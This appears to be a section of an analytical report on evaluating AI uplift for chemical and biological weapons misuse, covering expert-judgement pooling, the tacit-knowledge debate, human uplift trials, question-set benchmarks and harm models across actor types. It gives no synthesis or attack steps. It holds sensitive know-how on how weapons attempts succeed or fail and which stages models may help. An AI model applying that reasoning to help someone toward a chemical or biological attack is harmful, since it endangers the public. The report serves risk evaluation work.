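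An expert could be well calibrated simply by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, *I*, which is higher for narrower ranges:

I = average over questions of Σ eₖ ln(eₖ / rₖ)

Here *rₖ* is the fraction of a background range that interval *k* covers, and the background range is slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value together. Each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores:

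wᵢ = CᵢIᵢ / Σ CⱼIⱼ if Cᵢ is at least α, and otherwise 0

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The sum in the first line includes only experts who meet the cut-off α. The analyst sets α at the level that gives the pool the best score on the test questions. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an overconfident expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

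Cooke's method normally combines whole probability distributions. An evaluator would ask each expert for low, middle and high estimates of how many of a hundred such teams would succeed. The formula above applies the same weights to single probabilities to allow comparison with the other rules. If the expert who said 2% did best on the test and the weights were 80%, 15% and 5%, the pooled figure would be about 4%. If the expert who said 40% did best and the weights were reversed, it would be 33%.

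Credentials are a poor guide to calibration, which is a strong reason to test experts. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies conducted up to March 2015, with about 320 experts. Only 87 had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, the scores of nine specialists ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. The performance-weighted pool used only two of them. Performance weighting and equal weighting gave similar median estimates, but the ranges from equal weighting were 34% wider on average.

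Some early tests of the method were too lenient. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests judged the pool by Cooke's own scores, on the same questions used to set the weights. When analysts instead set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

A more serious drawback for a small panel is that the pool may contain only one expert. This happened in 15 of the 33 studies with the fixed-weight version of the method, partly because of the cut-off. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), pools with an optimised cut-off gained little or nothing over equal weights on new questions, while pools without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19%. An evaluator of chemical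 misuse who uses performance weights would probably do better without the cut-off.

### Why good test questions are scarce

A test question has to come from the experts' own field and resemble the question the evaluator wants answered. The experts must not know the answer, but the analyst must know it by the time of the analysis. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts answer them no better than anyone else, and an expert's score on them doesn't predict how well that expert judges matters in the field. In the Great Lakes study, the researchers asked about fishing and water use in 2006, and government agencies later published the figures.

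No agency publishes yearly figures on how far secret chemical weapons projects got. Well-known cases are no use as test questions because specialists remember how they ended, and the answers to questions about obscure cases are often disputed. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) says that secrecy requirements and bans on testing obscure AI's real effect on weapons development, and that evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is often confidential. A government could write test questions from classified files, but the specialists best placed to answer them may have read the same files.

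The nearest published examples concern political violence. Calleo reanalysed a study in which experts estimated quantities such as the number of terrorist attacks in each region of the world in 2016. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the optimised pool gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Part of the problem was that the correct answers were related. A worldwide rise in violence would push many of them in the same direction, making one surprise look like several mistakes. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the scores, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

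Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions. Each extra question also takes up the experts' time, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes.

Evaluators could write better questions for individual stages. They might ask chemists to forecast the results of a harmless laboratory trial, as Parry and colleagues did in biology, and ask terrorism specialists to estimate unpublished breakdowns of an incident database. The weights should then apply only to the stage that the questions tested. Colson and Cooke cite the view that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. This may be true of some stages, since whether a group holds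 together for six months is such an outcome.

### When not to pool

All of these rules assume that the experts answered the same question. If the 2% was for a team without a workplace and the 40% was for a team with one, the average of 21% describes neither team. The evaluator should report the two actors separately. If a combined figure is needed, each estimate should be weighted by how common that actor is. For example, if nine in ten teams lacked a workplace, the combined chance would be about 6%.

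Pooling also fails when experts hold different evidence. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 3%, and each learns a different, independent fact that triples the team's odds of success. Both then answer 8.5%, so any average is also 8.5%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by nine and answer 22%. The experts need to share the facts and answer again. If secrecy prevents this, a cleared reviewer can at least check whether they relied on the same evidence.

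Expert judgements are hardest to combine when the experts disagree about how the world works. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, allows analysts to average experts' estimates of a quantity, but not incompatible models of the process that produces it. PBL bases this distinction on *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996). It also warns that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. For example, if one expert is worried and two are sceptical, it does not follow that the worried view has a one-in-three chance of being correct.

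### How to find the premise that divides the experts

The evaluator can compare the experts' answers stage by stage, with each answer conditional on success at the earlier stages. The table uses invented answers from the panel's most sceptical and most worried members.

| Stage | Sceptical expert | Worried expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Materials | 70% | 80% | 1.1 |
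| Practical skill | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Scale, delivery and secrecy | 65% | 70% | 1.1 |
| All stages | 2% | 40% | 20 |

The evaluator multiplies the estimates for each stage, so the ratios between the two experts' estimates also multiply. Practical skill accounts for nearly all of the twentyfold gap. To check this, the evaluator swaps the experts' answers for that stage, which raises the sceptic's overall estimate to 33% and lowers the worried expert's to 2.5%.

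The facilitator then asks both experts why they differ about skill and writes the reason as a statement that could be true or false, such as "A trained chemist with written guidance can learn the remaining practical skills alone within six months." Each expert gives one overall estimate assuming the statement is true and another assuming it is false. If the two experts now roughly agree under each assumption, the statement is the premise that divided them. If they still disagree, they differ on at least one other premise.

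The result is a conditional report, which puts the team's chance of success at 33% to 40% if the premise is true and 2% to 2.5% if it is false. At the midpoints of these ranges, the overall chance exceeds 10% if the premise is more than about 23% likely. The third expert's answer of 5% is consistent with giving the premise about an 8% chance and agreeing with the others on everything else. A linear average of the two extreme experts' answers would in effect have given the premise a 50% chance, only because one expert was on each side.

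### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists in biological weapons disagree about how far the need for tacit knowledge prevents inexperienced people from making a weapon. Evaluators of chemical misuse face the same question, though most of the evidence concerns biological weapons.

Brent and McKelvey argue in their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex explosives chemistry before an attack in 2011, despite having no formal scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says the case is meant to show that accessible information, persistence and repeated troubleshooting can replace formal expertise.

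Brent and McKelvey also question the concept of tacit knowledge itself. They break practical competence into elements and ask whether a language model can put each one into words, since knowledge that can be put into words is no longer tacit. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They conclude that existing assessments underestimate how much models help both non-experts and people who already have skills.

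Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, answers with evidence from the Soviet biological programme. One institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant had trained staff and a state's resources, but it still took five years to produce the weapon. The written instructions were not enough, and the staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. They then spent three years adapting the process to local conditions.

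Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the argument about words covers only one kind of tacit knowledge. Some skills are unconscious, so the people who have them can't describe them. Other knowledge is spread across a team, with no member holding all of it, or lies in how an organisation works. A model's instructions may also contain errors that a novice can't recognise. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book presents tacit knowledge as the main obstacle to weapons development, according to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of the book.

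Brent and McKelvey's best answer is that the extremist worked alone, so a team's shared knowledge cannot be necessary for every demanding technical project. Such knowledge may matter more to a state that wants to reproduce a particular military weapon than to a person who will accept anything that works.

But the extremist's case also supports part of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show that written instructions were not enough, because he kept running into practical problems and had to make choices that depended on his circumstances. He seems to have acquired tacit knowledge through practice. His case is known because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. His success with explosives does not show that he could have made or delivered a toxic agent.

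Other scholars don't fit neatly on either side. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, published eight years before ChatGPT's release, Revill and Jefferson (2014) say that discussions of weapons programmes often marginalise tacit knowledge, but also that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of it. Vogel, in *Bioweapons proliferation*, argues that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are inadequate for assessing the threat or designing policy. This is a problem both for people who cite tacit knowledge as a reassurance without saying which skills they mean and for those who say the barrier has gone.

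Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides draw on evidence about different actors. The Soviet evidence is about a state producing a military weapon at scale, and the Norwegian evidence is about a patient individual with a much smaller aim. Both sides accept that people can learn by practising. Ouagrham-Gormley says a group could build up the necessary knowledge over time, and that its speed would depend on its initial expertise and on whether its members can learn while hiding from the authorities. The remaining question is how much practice a given actor needs, and whether that actor has the time, money and secrecy for it.

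If an evaluator asked a panel "Is tacit knowledge still a barrier?", the answers would cover all of these actors at once. For the expert-backed team, it would be better to ask whether a chemist's general training and the model can together replace experience of this particular work within six months. A novice lacks the general training too, so the model would have to make up for both. An expert could therefore reasonably think that tacit knowledge stops the novice but not the team.

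### Leaning towards the more worried expert

Some disagreements remain after all of this, and the developer still has to decide. One policy is to follow whichever expert is most worried. A successful attack could be far worse than an unnecessary restriction, and the worried expert may know something that the others don't. If most of the panel trained in the same programme, that expert may also be its only independent member.

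However, this policy becomes stricter as the panel grows. Suppose the true chance of success is below the limit, and each expert independently has a 10% chance of giving a figure above it. The chance that at least one expert does so is 27% for a panel of three and 65% for a panel of ten. A developer who wanted to avoid restrictions would have a reason to consult fewer experts. The linear average doesn't have this flaw. If one expert says 40% and the others all say 3%, the average is 15% for a panel of three but 7% for a panel of ten.

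Following the most worried expert can also count the same caution twice. If safeguards cost *c* and would prevent an attack that causes harm *H*, they are worth having when

p × H > c, or p > c / H

If the harm from the attack would be ten times the cost of the safeguards, the limit is 10%. The limit is low because the harm is large, so it already allows for the severity of the attack. A developer who compares the highest estimate with that limit, instead of the best estimate, adds a second margin in the probability. There may be good reasons for a second margin, such as serious doubt about the panel, but the developer should state its size and the reason for it.

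Ouagrham-Gormley warns that starting from worst-case scenarios can hide the difficulties that real users have with AI-generated instructions. She also says that several biosecurity projects launched after the September 11 attacks proved costly and ineffective. In chemistry, much of the harm from excessive caution would fall on legitimate users.

It therefore makes sense to let one worried expert trigger further work, but not to let that expert's number decide the verdict. The evaluator should first find out whether the expert misread the question or knows something the others don't. If either is true, the evaluator should ask the panel again. If the disagreement depends on an untested premise, the developer can apply temporary safeguards while someone tests it. These burden legitimate users less than a permanent restriction, provided the developer sets a date for reviewing the decision.

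## What controlled studies can test about the assumed actor

Experts disagree about some premises, and evaluators can test some of these by giving real people a task and seeing whether a model helps them. To run such a trial, evaluators have to define a word like "novice" by deciding whom to recruit, how long to give them and what to supply. The result holds for people with that background, time and supplies, and applying it to anyone else requires further argument.

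Few trials have covered chemical weapons. Gupta and colleagues compare theirs with ten other studies, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology.

### A planning trial with an assumed budget of $7,500

Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to write attack plans for each type of CBRN weapon, some with an unreleased AI model and some without. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and staff checked each registrant against the education limits described earlier. Each participant in the chemical part took the role of a lone actor with $7,500.

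The organisers divided the participants into three groups and tried to balance them by previous experience with language models.

| Group | People in the chemical part | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | Plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with the model |
| B | 47 | Plan with a search engine | Did not return |
| C | 45 | Plan with the model | Did not return |

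Gupta and colleagues compared Group C's plans with everyone's search-engine plans to test whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift. They also compared Group A's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans to test whether the model helps people improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

The paper says the other participants received a search engine "instead" of the model. If Group C had no search engine, the generative comparison is between the model alone and web search. A real actor could use both and might do better than either group.

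At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed, and facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed its use. The technical experts assessed the science. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, policing or the military, assessed the rest, including the chance that security forces would intervene. If two scores differed by three points on an eleven-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert joined. The raters scored each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so a bad stage did not lower the score for the next.

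Twelve technical experts scored the 182 plans from the chemical part, counting Group A's revisions separately, and each expert scored about 30 on average. A panel of three can offer far less expert judgement.

The paper reports 527 participants, but its group sizes add up to 531. It also reports 67 raters but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78. The second discrepancy probably comes from counting some experts twice. The paper lists 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts who "largely coincided", and if they were the same 11 people, the total is exactly 67. The four extra participants have no similar explanation, but even if all four were wrongly counted in the chemical part, it would still have had 133 people, so the error could hardly change the result.

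### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as "material" uplift. For a measure with range *R*, such as the accuracy of one stage, the two gains are:

G = average for Group C − average for all search-engine plans

V = Group A's average on the second day − Group A's average on the first day

The model provides material uplift if, on at least one measure, both *G* and *V* are at least 0.1*R* and statistically significant at the 5% level. 0.1*R* is one point on the eleven-point scales or ten percentage points on a probability. Because a few of many tests will look significant by chance, the researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

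In the chemical part of the study, no measure met the whole rule. The technical scores showed no uplift. Some operational scores rose by nearly the required amount when people revised their plans with the model, but plans written with the model from the start did not show the same improvement. Of the study's four parts, one for each type of weapon, only the radiological part showed material uplift. Amazon then added protections for that subject, and the researchers report that the model no longer exceeded the limits when they retested it.

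### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

The same experts rated the model's teaching on a four-point scale, where the third point meant that it taught as well as an educator with a doctorate and experience teaching non-experts. In the chemical part, 69% of the ratings reached that point or higher. The paper describes the rated items as plans in one place and as sampled conversations in another. If they were plans, 69% is about 62 of the 90 that people wrote or revised with the model.

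This is consistent with the finding of no material uplift, because the 69% measures the quality of the help, while uplift measures how much better people did than they would have with a search engine. Recorded university lectures also provide expert-level instruction, and anyone can watch them. The experts rated only model-assisted work on the teaching scale, so nobody knows how the material other participants found online would have scored.

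The radiological part shows that the teaching score is a poor indicator of uplift. The share of expert-level ratings there was 68%, almost the same as in chemistry, yet the model provided material uplift.

A participant also has to turn good instruction into a workable plan, and the assumed resources limit how far that can go. Suppose better knowledge raises the chance of clearing the knowledge stage from 50% to 80%. For an actor with a 10% chance of getting through everything else, the overall chance rises from 5% to 8%, well short of the ten-point margin. For a team with a 60% chance, it rises from 30% to 48%, which exceeds the margin, so the same model answers would pass the test for one actor and fail it for the other.

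These figures are invented, and the argument applies only to scores for a whole plan. The raters scored each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so a large gain in chemical knowledge should still have raised the technical scores for individual stages. Those scores did not rise, so the more likely explanation is that people with a course or two in chemistry could find comparable technical material with a search engine, or could not use the better explanations they received.

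The researchers also measured how often the model gave practical scientific instruction, and found it in 97.8% of the chemical cases. They used a keyword search, which counted a conversation if a single reply contained both an instructional term such as "steps" and a scientific one such as "gram". A bread recipe would meet that criterion, so readers can infer almost nothing about danger from this figure.

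### How far the chemical result reaches

Nobody carried out the plans, and nobody could have allowed it, so every score is an expert's forecast, subject to the errors described earlier. Some of the forecasts look doubtful. Asked the same question about the same revised chemical plans, the technical experts put the chance of releasing the agent as intended at 11% on average, while the operational experts put it at 28%.

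The technical experts also gave chemical plans almost the same chance of causing mass casualties as of releasing the agent at all. Taken literally, this means nearly every successful release would injure or kill at least a hundred people. About one in twenty of the recorded chemical attacks discussed earlier harmed that many people. Many of those attackers were less ambitious than the actor in the exercise, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

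Such errors affect estimates of uplift less than estimates of absolute risk. If the raters were equally optimistic about every plan, subtracting one group's average from another's would cancel the optimism. It would not cancel if a language model made weak plans read better. The experts were told not to penalise short bullet points that included the necessary steps, which partly guarded against this.

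The revision comparison has a different weakness. Group A had four more hours as well as the model, so the improvement in the chemical plans' operational scores could have come from the model, the extra time or a night's sleep. No group spent a second day revising with only a search engine. If Group B had done so, the researchers could have separated the model's effect from the other two.

That gap is a good reason to require a gain in both comparisons, because extra time cannot explain a difference between groups that had only one day each. But the requirement makes real effects easier to miss. If the true gain on some measure is exactly ten points, the measured gain will fall below ten about half the time by chance. If the two comparisons were independent, both would reach ten points only a quarter of the time. They share Group A's first-day scores, so they tend to pass or fail together,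 and the chance that both reach ten points is probably between a quarter and a half.

The significance test lowers the odds further. A chemical plan received up to 29 average scores, from five measures on each of five stages and four on the plan as a whole. Suppose the researchers corrected for 29 tests and plans typically varied by 20 points around their group's average. The generative comparison would then need a measured gain of about 11.4 points to be significant. It would detect a true gain of 10 points about 35% of the time and one of 15 points about 84% of the time, without accounting for the revision comparison. However, a model has to meet the rule on only one measure to fail the developer's test, so a model that helped with everything would have many chances to fail.

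A finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not rule out material uplift. On the same assumptions, a measured gain of four points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 11, which includes gains the researchers would call material. A developer could rule out material uplift only if the upper end of the interval were below ten points.

The result also doesn't cover trained people. Gupta and colleagues excluded them because, they argue, most safety policies are about whether a model enables people who previously posed no credible threat, and including people with existing skills would inflate the measured effect.

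The second reason is weak. Trained people would bring their skills to both the model group and the search-engine group, so comparing the groups would cancel out the effect of those skills. Averaging novices and chemists together would be a mistake, but the researchers could have reported results for each separately. OpenAI reported doing something similar in biology in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students, and finding at most mild uplift.

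The first reason applies to policies about novices, but not to Anthropic's threshold for a well-resourced team or to any evaluation concerned with an expert-backed team. Such a team differs from the assumed actor in knowledge, budget and size, and the trial varied none of these. Its result from lone non-experts therefore cannot show whether such a team would gain more or less from the model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

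A planning exercise cannot test practical skill. The best evidence on practical skill comes from a biology trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked experts to predict. In that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

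The language-model group had access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

The completion rates given earlier for the three core tasks rest on only five successes among 76 people without models and four among 77 with them. The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

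The smaller steps are more informative. In growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data also fit no benefit.

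The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show healthy cells or a steady hand. Models often gave wrong details for the task that required the most specialised choices, and novices had little way to notice the errors. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

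Novices with models did much better on tasks they could do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that they outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Gupta and colleagues put the accuracy gain at about fourfold. A developer who had seen only the computer-based study would have expected a far larger effect in the laboratory trial than it found.

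The next table shows which parts of the resource baseline each kind of trial tested.

| Part of the baseline | Planning trial, chemical part | Laboratory trial, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Real: some chemistry, no degree | Real: little laboratory experience |
| Practical skill | Not tested | Real |
| Money | Imagined: $7,500 | Organisers paid |
| Time | Real: six or ten hours | Real: eight weeks |
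| Facilities | Imagined | Organisers supplied a full laboratory |
| Organisation | One person | One person, with outside help blocked |
| Secrecy | Experts estimated it | Not tested |

Neither trial gave participants an actor's real budget or workplace. The laboratory trial's low completion rate is more striking because the organisers provided everything the novices needed. The planning trial represented preparation time least well. Its raters were told that a real adversary might have weeks or months to prepare, but they could only allow for thin descriptions, not for what a person would learn in that time.

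The laboratory results also go out of date. Participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for newer models or for novices with more practice using them.

### What a harmless chemistry trial could add

The laboratory result does not directly apply to chemistry. Growing cells and making a compound require different skills, and a chemical attack depends more on quantity than a biological one does. A chemistry trial could measure this with work unrelated to weapons, such as a teaching-laboratory exercise with a harmless product.

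*It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a recent chemistry PhD, argues that evaluators should test chemical capabilities instead of asking about lists of dangerous substances. Much of a chemist's skill lies in recognising that a mixture "doesn't look right", interpreting an unusual reading or adapting to imperfect equipment. A procedure that works with a tiny quantity may also behave differently with a large one. A harmless trial could therefore ask participants to find the cause of a planted fault, get the same result several times in a row, and then repeat the exercise in a larger batch.

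Such a trial could also vary the actor, which neither existing trial did. Organisers could recruit novices and trained chemists, give half of each group the model as well as web search, and compare how much the model helped each group. They could also assign different budgets and deadlines at random. If the model helped only participants with enough money to recover from a failed attempt, that would be direct evidence that uplift depends on the resource baseline.

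The number of people a trial needs depends largely on how difficult the task is. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 435 people in each group. If half the participants could complete the task unaided, detecting a rise to 70% would take about 93 per group. At that difficulty, a trial with aided and unaided groups of both novices and chemists would need about 370 people in total. Showing that one actor gains 20 points more than the other would take roughly twice as many. Testing teams of four would require still more people, because each team counts as a single result.

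Organisers should pilot the tasks before settling on these numbers. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it was much easier than they had thought, and two other tasks were much harder.

A harmless trial would not test whether someone could get controlled materials, hide the work or deliver an agent. It also would not test whether a model's safeguards hold, because innocent requests would not trigger them. Its results would inform one stage of the kind of estimate described earlier, the stage at which specialists disagree most about tacit knowledge.

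### What question sets leave out

Trials of any kind are rare for chemistry. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer ran an uplift trial with human participants for biology, but for chemistry relied on the multiple-choice questions described earlier. The developer acknowledges that these questions do not test whether the model would give dangerous help in a conversation.

Evaluators often compare a model's score on such questions with a baseline set by human experts. The 43.3% chemistry baseline in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes from two people. The laboratory reports that two specialists had up to a week for the matching biology questions, where the baseline is 60.5%.

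Two chemists are too few to show how well experts in general would score. Their average was 43.3%, and even if their scores had differed by only five points, the 95% confidence interval for the average expert would run from about 12% to 75%. That range includes both random guessing, at 25%, and a small model's score of 53.7%. Chemists also specialise, so two others might have known the answers to different questions. A model that scores above 43.3% has therefore beaten the average of two chemists working without reference books, which is weak evidence that it could replace the specialist on a team.

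The laboratory's report also describes different kinds of actor, but its tests do not distinguish between them. It lists four kinds, from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of researchers, and cites expert hypotheses about which of them would gain from each capability. Every model answers the same questions whichever actor is assumed, so the scores cannot show whether a novice or a research group would gain more. The report calls human trials the most direct way to measure risk and treats its automated tests as a preliminary screen.

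Scale AI released DualChem in October 2026 with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. It improves on older question sets in some respects. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 expert-written questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale has kept them private so that developers cannot train models on them. About 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

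Scale's research lead told FedScoop the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model alone. A score of 67% does not measure that, because how useful the answers are depends on who reads them. Suppose a project needs five correct answers. A novice who accepts whatever the model provides has a 13.5% chance of getting all five right. A chemist who recognises each wrong answer and asks once more has a 56% chance, if the second answer is independent of the first. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the chemist's real advantage would be smaller.

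A novice also cannot rely on the model to flag its own errors. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that an earlier set of models outperformed chemists in every topic but could not accurately judge their own performance. Newer models may be better at this. A trial could test whether novices can tell which answers to trust.

In DualChem, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low. An actor who asks such questions may therefore not need the AI skill to defeat safeguards. Many of the questions also have legitimate uses, so a high rate of answers is not in itself a failure.

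Scores on harmless chemistry have a similar limit. In *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, OpenAI describes MedChemBench, its set of 99 problems from drug research. The best model earned 84.5% of the available credit. But Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that a slightly earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures and only about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. A trained chemist could supply some of the judgement the model lacked, but a novice could not. OpenAI also cautions that the results do not show whether models improve decisions in a laboratory.

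Question sets remain useful as an early check that takes little effort. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post that criticises current chemical tests, still defends recall questions because they can show that a model gives novices knowledge they could not otherwise get. But question sets become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology questions no longer provide information about new models, and that recent gains came mostly on the hardest ones.

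Evaluators could make question sets more informative by having people answer them with and without the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that an evaluation identify the actor, the tools that actor already has and the obstacle the model weakens. For a chemistry question set, this would mean asking novices and trained chemists to answer with web search alone, and comparable groups to answer with both web search and the model. Comparing their answers would give an estimate of the model's uplift for each type of actor at a fraction of the cost of a laboratory trial, though the estimate would cover only knowledge.

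## How the choice of actor changes thresholds and verdicts

A trial or an expert panel usually estimates how much a model helps one kind of actor. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards also needs to know how much harm the model would add across everyone who might use it. That added harm depends on how often each kind of actor tries to cause harm, how much the model helps them, and how much damage they could do.

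### Adding up harm across actors

A simple model multiplies these quantities for each class of actor and adds up the results:

added harm per year = Σ nᵢ × (sᵢ′ − sᵢ) × hᵢ

For actor class *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of attempts a year and *hᵢ* is the average harm from a successful attempt. The chance that an attempt succeeds is *sᵢ* with the comparison tools alone and *sᵢ′* when the actor also has the model. The difference in brackets is uplift.

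The evaluator has to use the same definition of an attempt for *n* and *s*. Counting every vague plan as an attempt gives a large *n* and should give a small *s*, while counting only groups that have already produced something gives a small *n* and a much larger *s*. Taking *n* from the first definition and *s* from the second would greatly overstate the harm. "Success" also needs a minimum, such as a hundred casualties, or the average harm will mix failed stunts with disasters.

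The figures in the next table are invented, and every success does the same harm.

| Actor | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.020 |
| Expert-backed teams | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.025 |
| State programmes | 0.05 | 80% | 82% | 0.001 |

The total is 0.046 added successes a year, or about one every 22 years. Teams and novices each account for roughly half of it.

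Suppose the developer's policy requires safeguards if a model at least triples an actor's chance of success. This model triples the chance for novices but only doubles it for teams, so only the novice result triggers safeguards. If the threshold is instead a gain of at least five percentage points, only the team result triggers them, because novices gain just 0.2 points. A developer who tested only teams under the tripling rule, or only novices under the five-point rule, would pass the model.

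Gupta and colleagues apply a margin of ten percentage points to non-experts. If an actor's chance of success starts at 0.1%, the model would have to raise it about a hundredfold to reach that margin. Their raters gave the chemical plans much higher chances than 0.1%, so reaching the margin took a smaller relative increase. Even so, a fixed margin in percentage points suits actors with a moderate chance of success better than actors who nearly always fail.

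In the example, state programmes account for more than half of the successful attacks before anyone uses the model (0.04 of 0.075 a year), but for only 2% of the increase. Evaluators will therefore pick a different actor depending on whether they ask which is most dangerous or where the model adds the most harm.

Small changes to the inputs can change how the actors rank. With 12.5 novice attempts a year instead of 10, novices would add as many successes as teams, and nobody knows the number of novice attempts that precisely. It is also unrealistic to assume that every successful chemical attack does equal harm, because the quantity released limits the damage. If a state's success did 50 times as much harm as a team's, states would add twice as much harm as teams, even though the model helps them so little.

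The formula also assumes that the model leaves the number of attempts unchanged. If it encourages more people to try, the evaluator has to compare total harm with and without it:

added harm per year = Σ (nᵢ′ × sᵢ′ − nᵢ × sᵢ) × hᵢ

If novices made 20 attempts a year instead of 10, their added successes would rise from 0.02 to 0.05. Their added successes would fall by half if half of them never consulted the model or were stopped by its safeguards.

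### A published model of biological attacks

Righetti's staged model of biological attacks, described earlier, is a published example of adding up risk across actors. Righetti built it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. Some estimates differ by type of person, but two are the same for everyone: the chance that a release becomes an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths if it does (2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million).

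Righetti links the scenario with more capable AI to results that evaluators could observe. In that scenario, a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and experts judge AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. A developer with such results could enter them into the risk model to estimate the change in risk.

The table multiplies Righetti's central estimates separately for each type of person, to find out who contributes the added risk.

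| Type of person | Number | Would try, per million a year | Annual chance of an epidemic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3, unchanged with AI | 0.12%, rising to 0.24% | 10% |
| Science graduate | 20 million | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.04%, rising to 0.87% | 69% |
| Other | 200 million | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 0.01%, rising to 0.26% | 21% |

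The totals, 0.17% and 1.4%, differ from the 0.15% and 1.0% that Righetti reports because Righetti ran simulations over ranges of values. Righetti also labels 67% for doctorate-holders and 33% for the others as the shares who would be caught or stopped, but the published totals fit better if these are the shares who get through, so the table treats them that way. Science graduates contribute most of the increase on either reading.

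Doctorate-holders account for about 70% of the risk before the AI improves, but only a tenth of the increase, even though their laboratory ability rises by the most percentage points. Evaluators who looked only for the largest percentage-point gain would therefore choose the group that contributes least to the increase in risk.

About half of the science graduates' risk in the AI scenario comes from the assumption that AI would double the share who try. Tests of a model's capability cannot check that assumption because it concerns motivation, and a trial that assigns participants a goal cannot show whether they would have chosen to pursue it.

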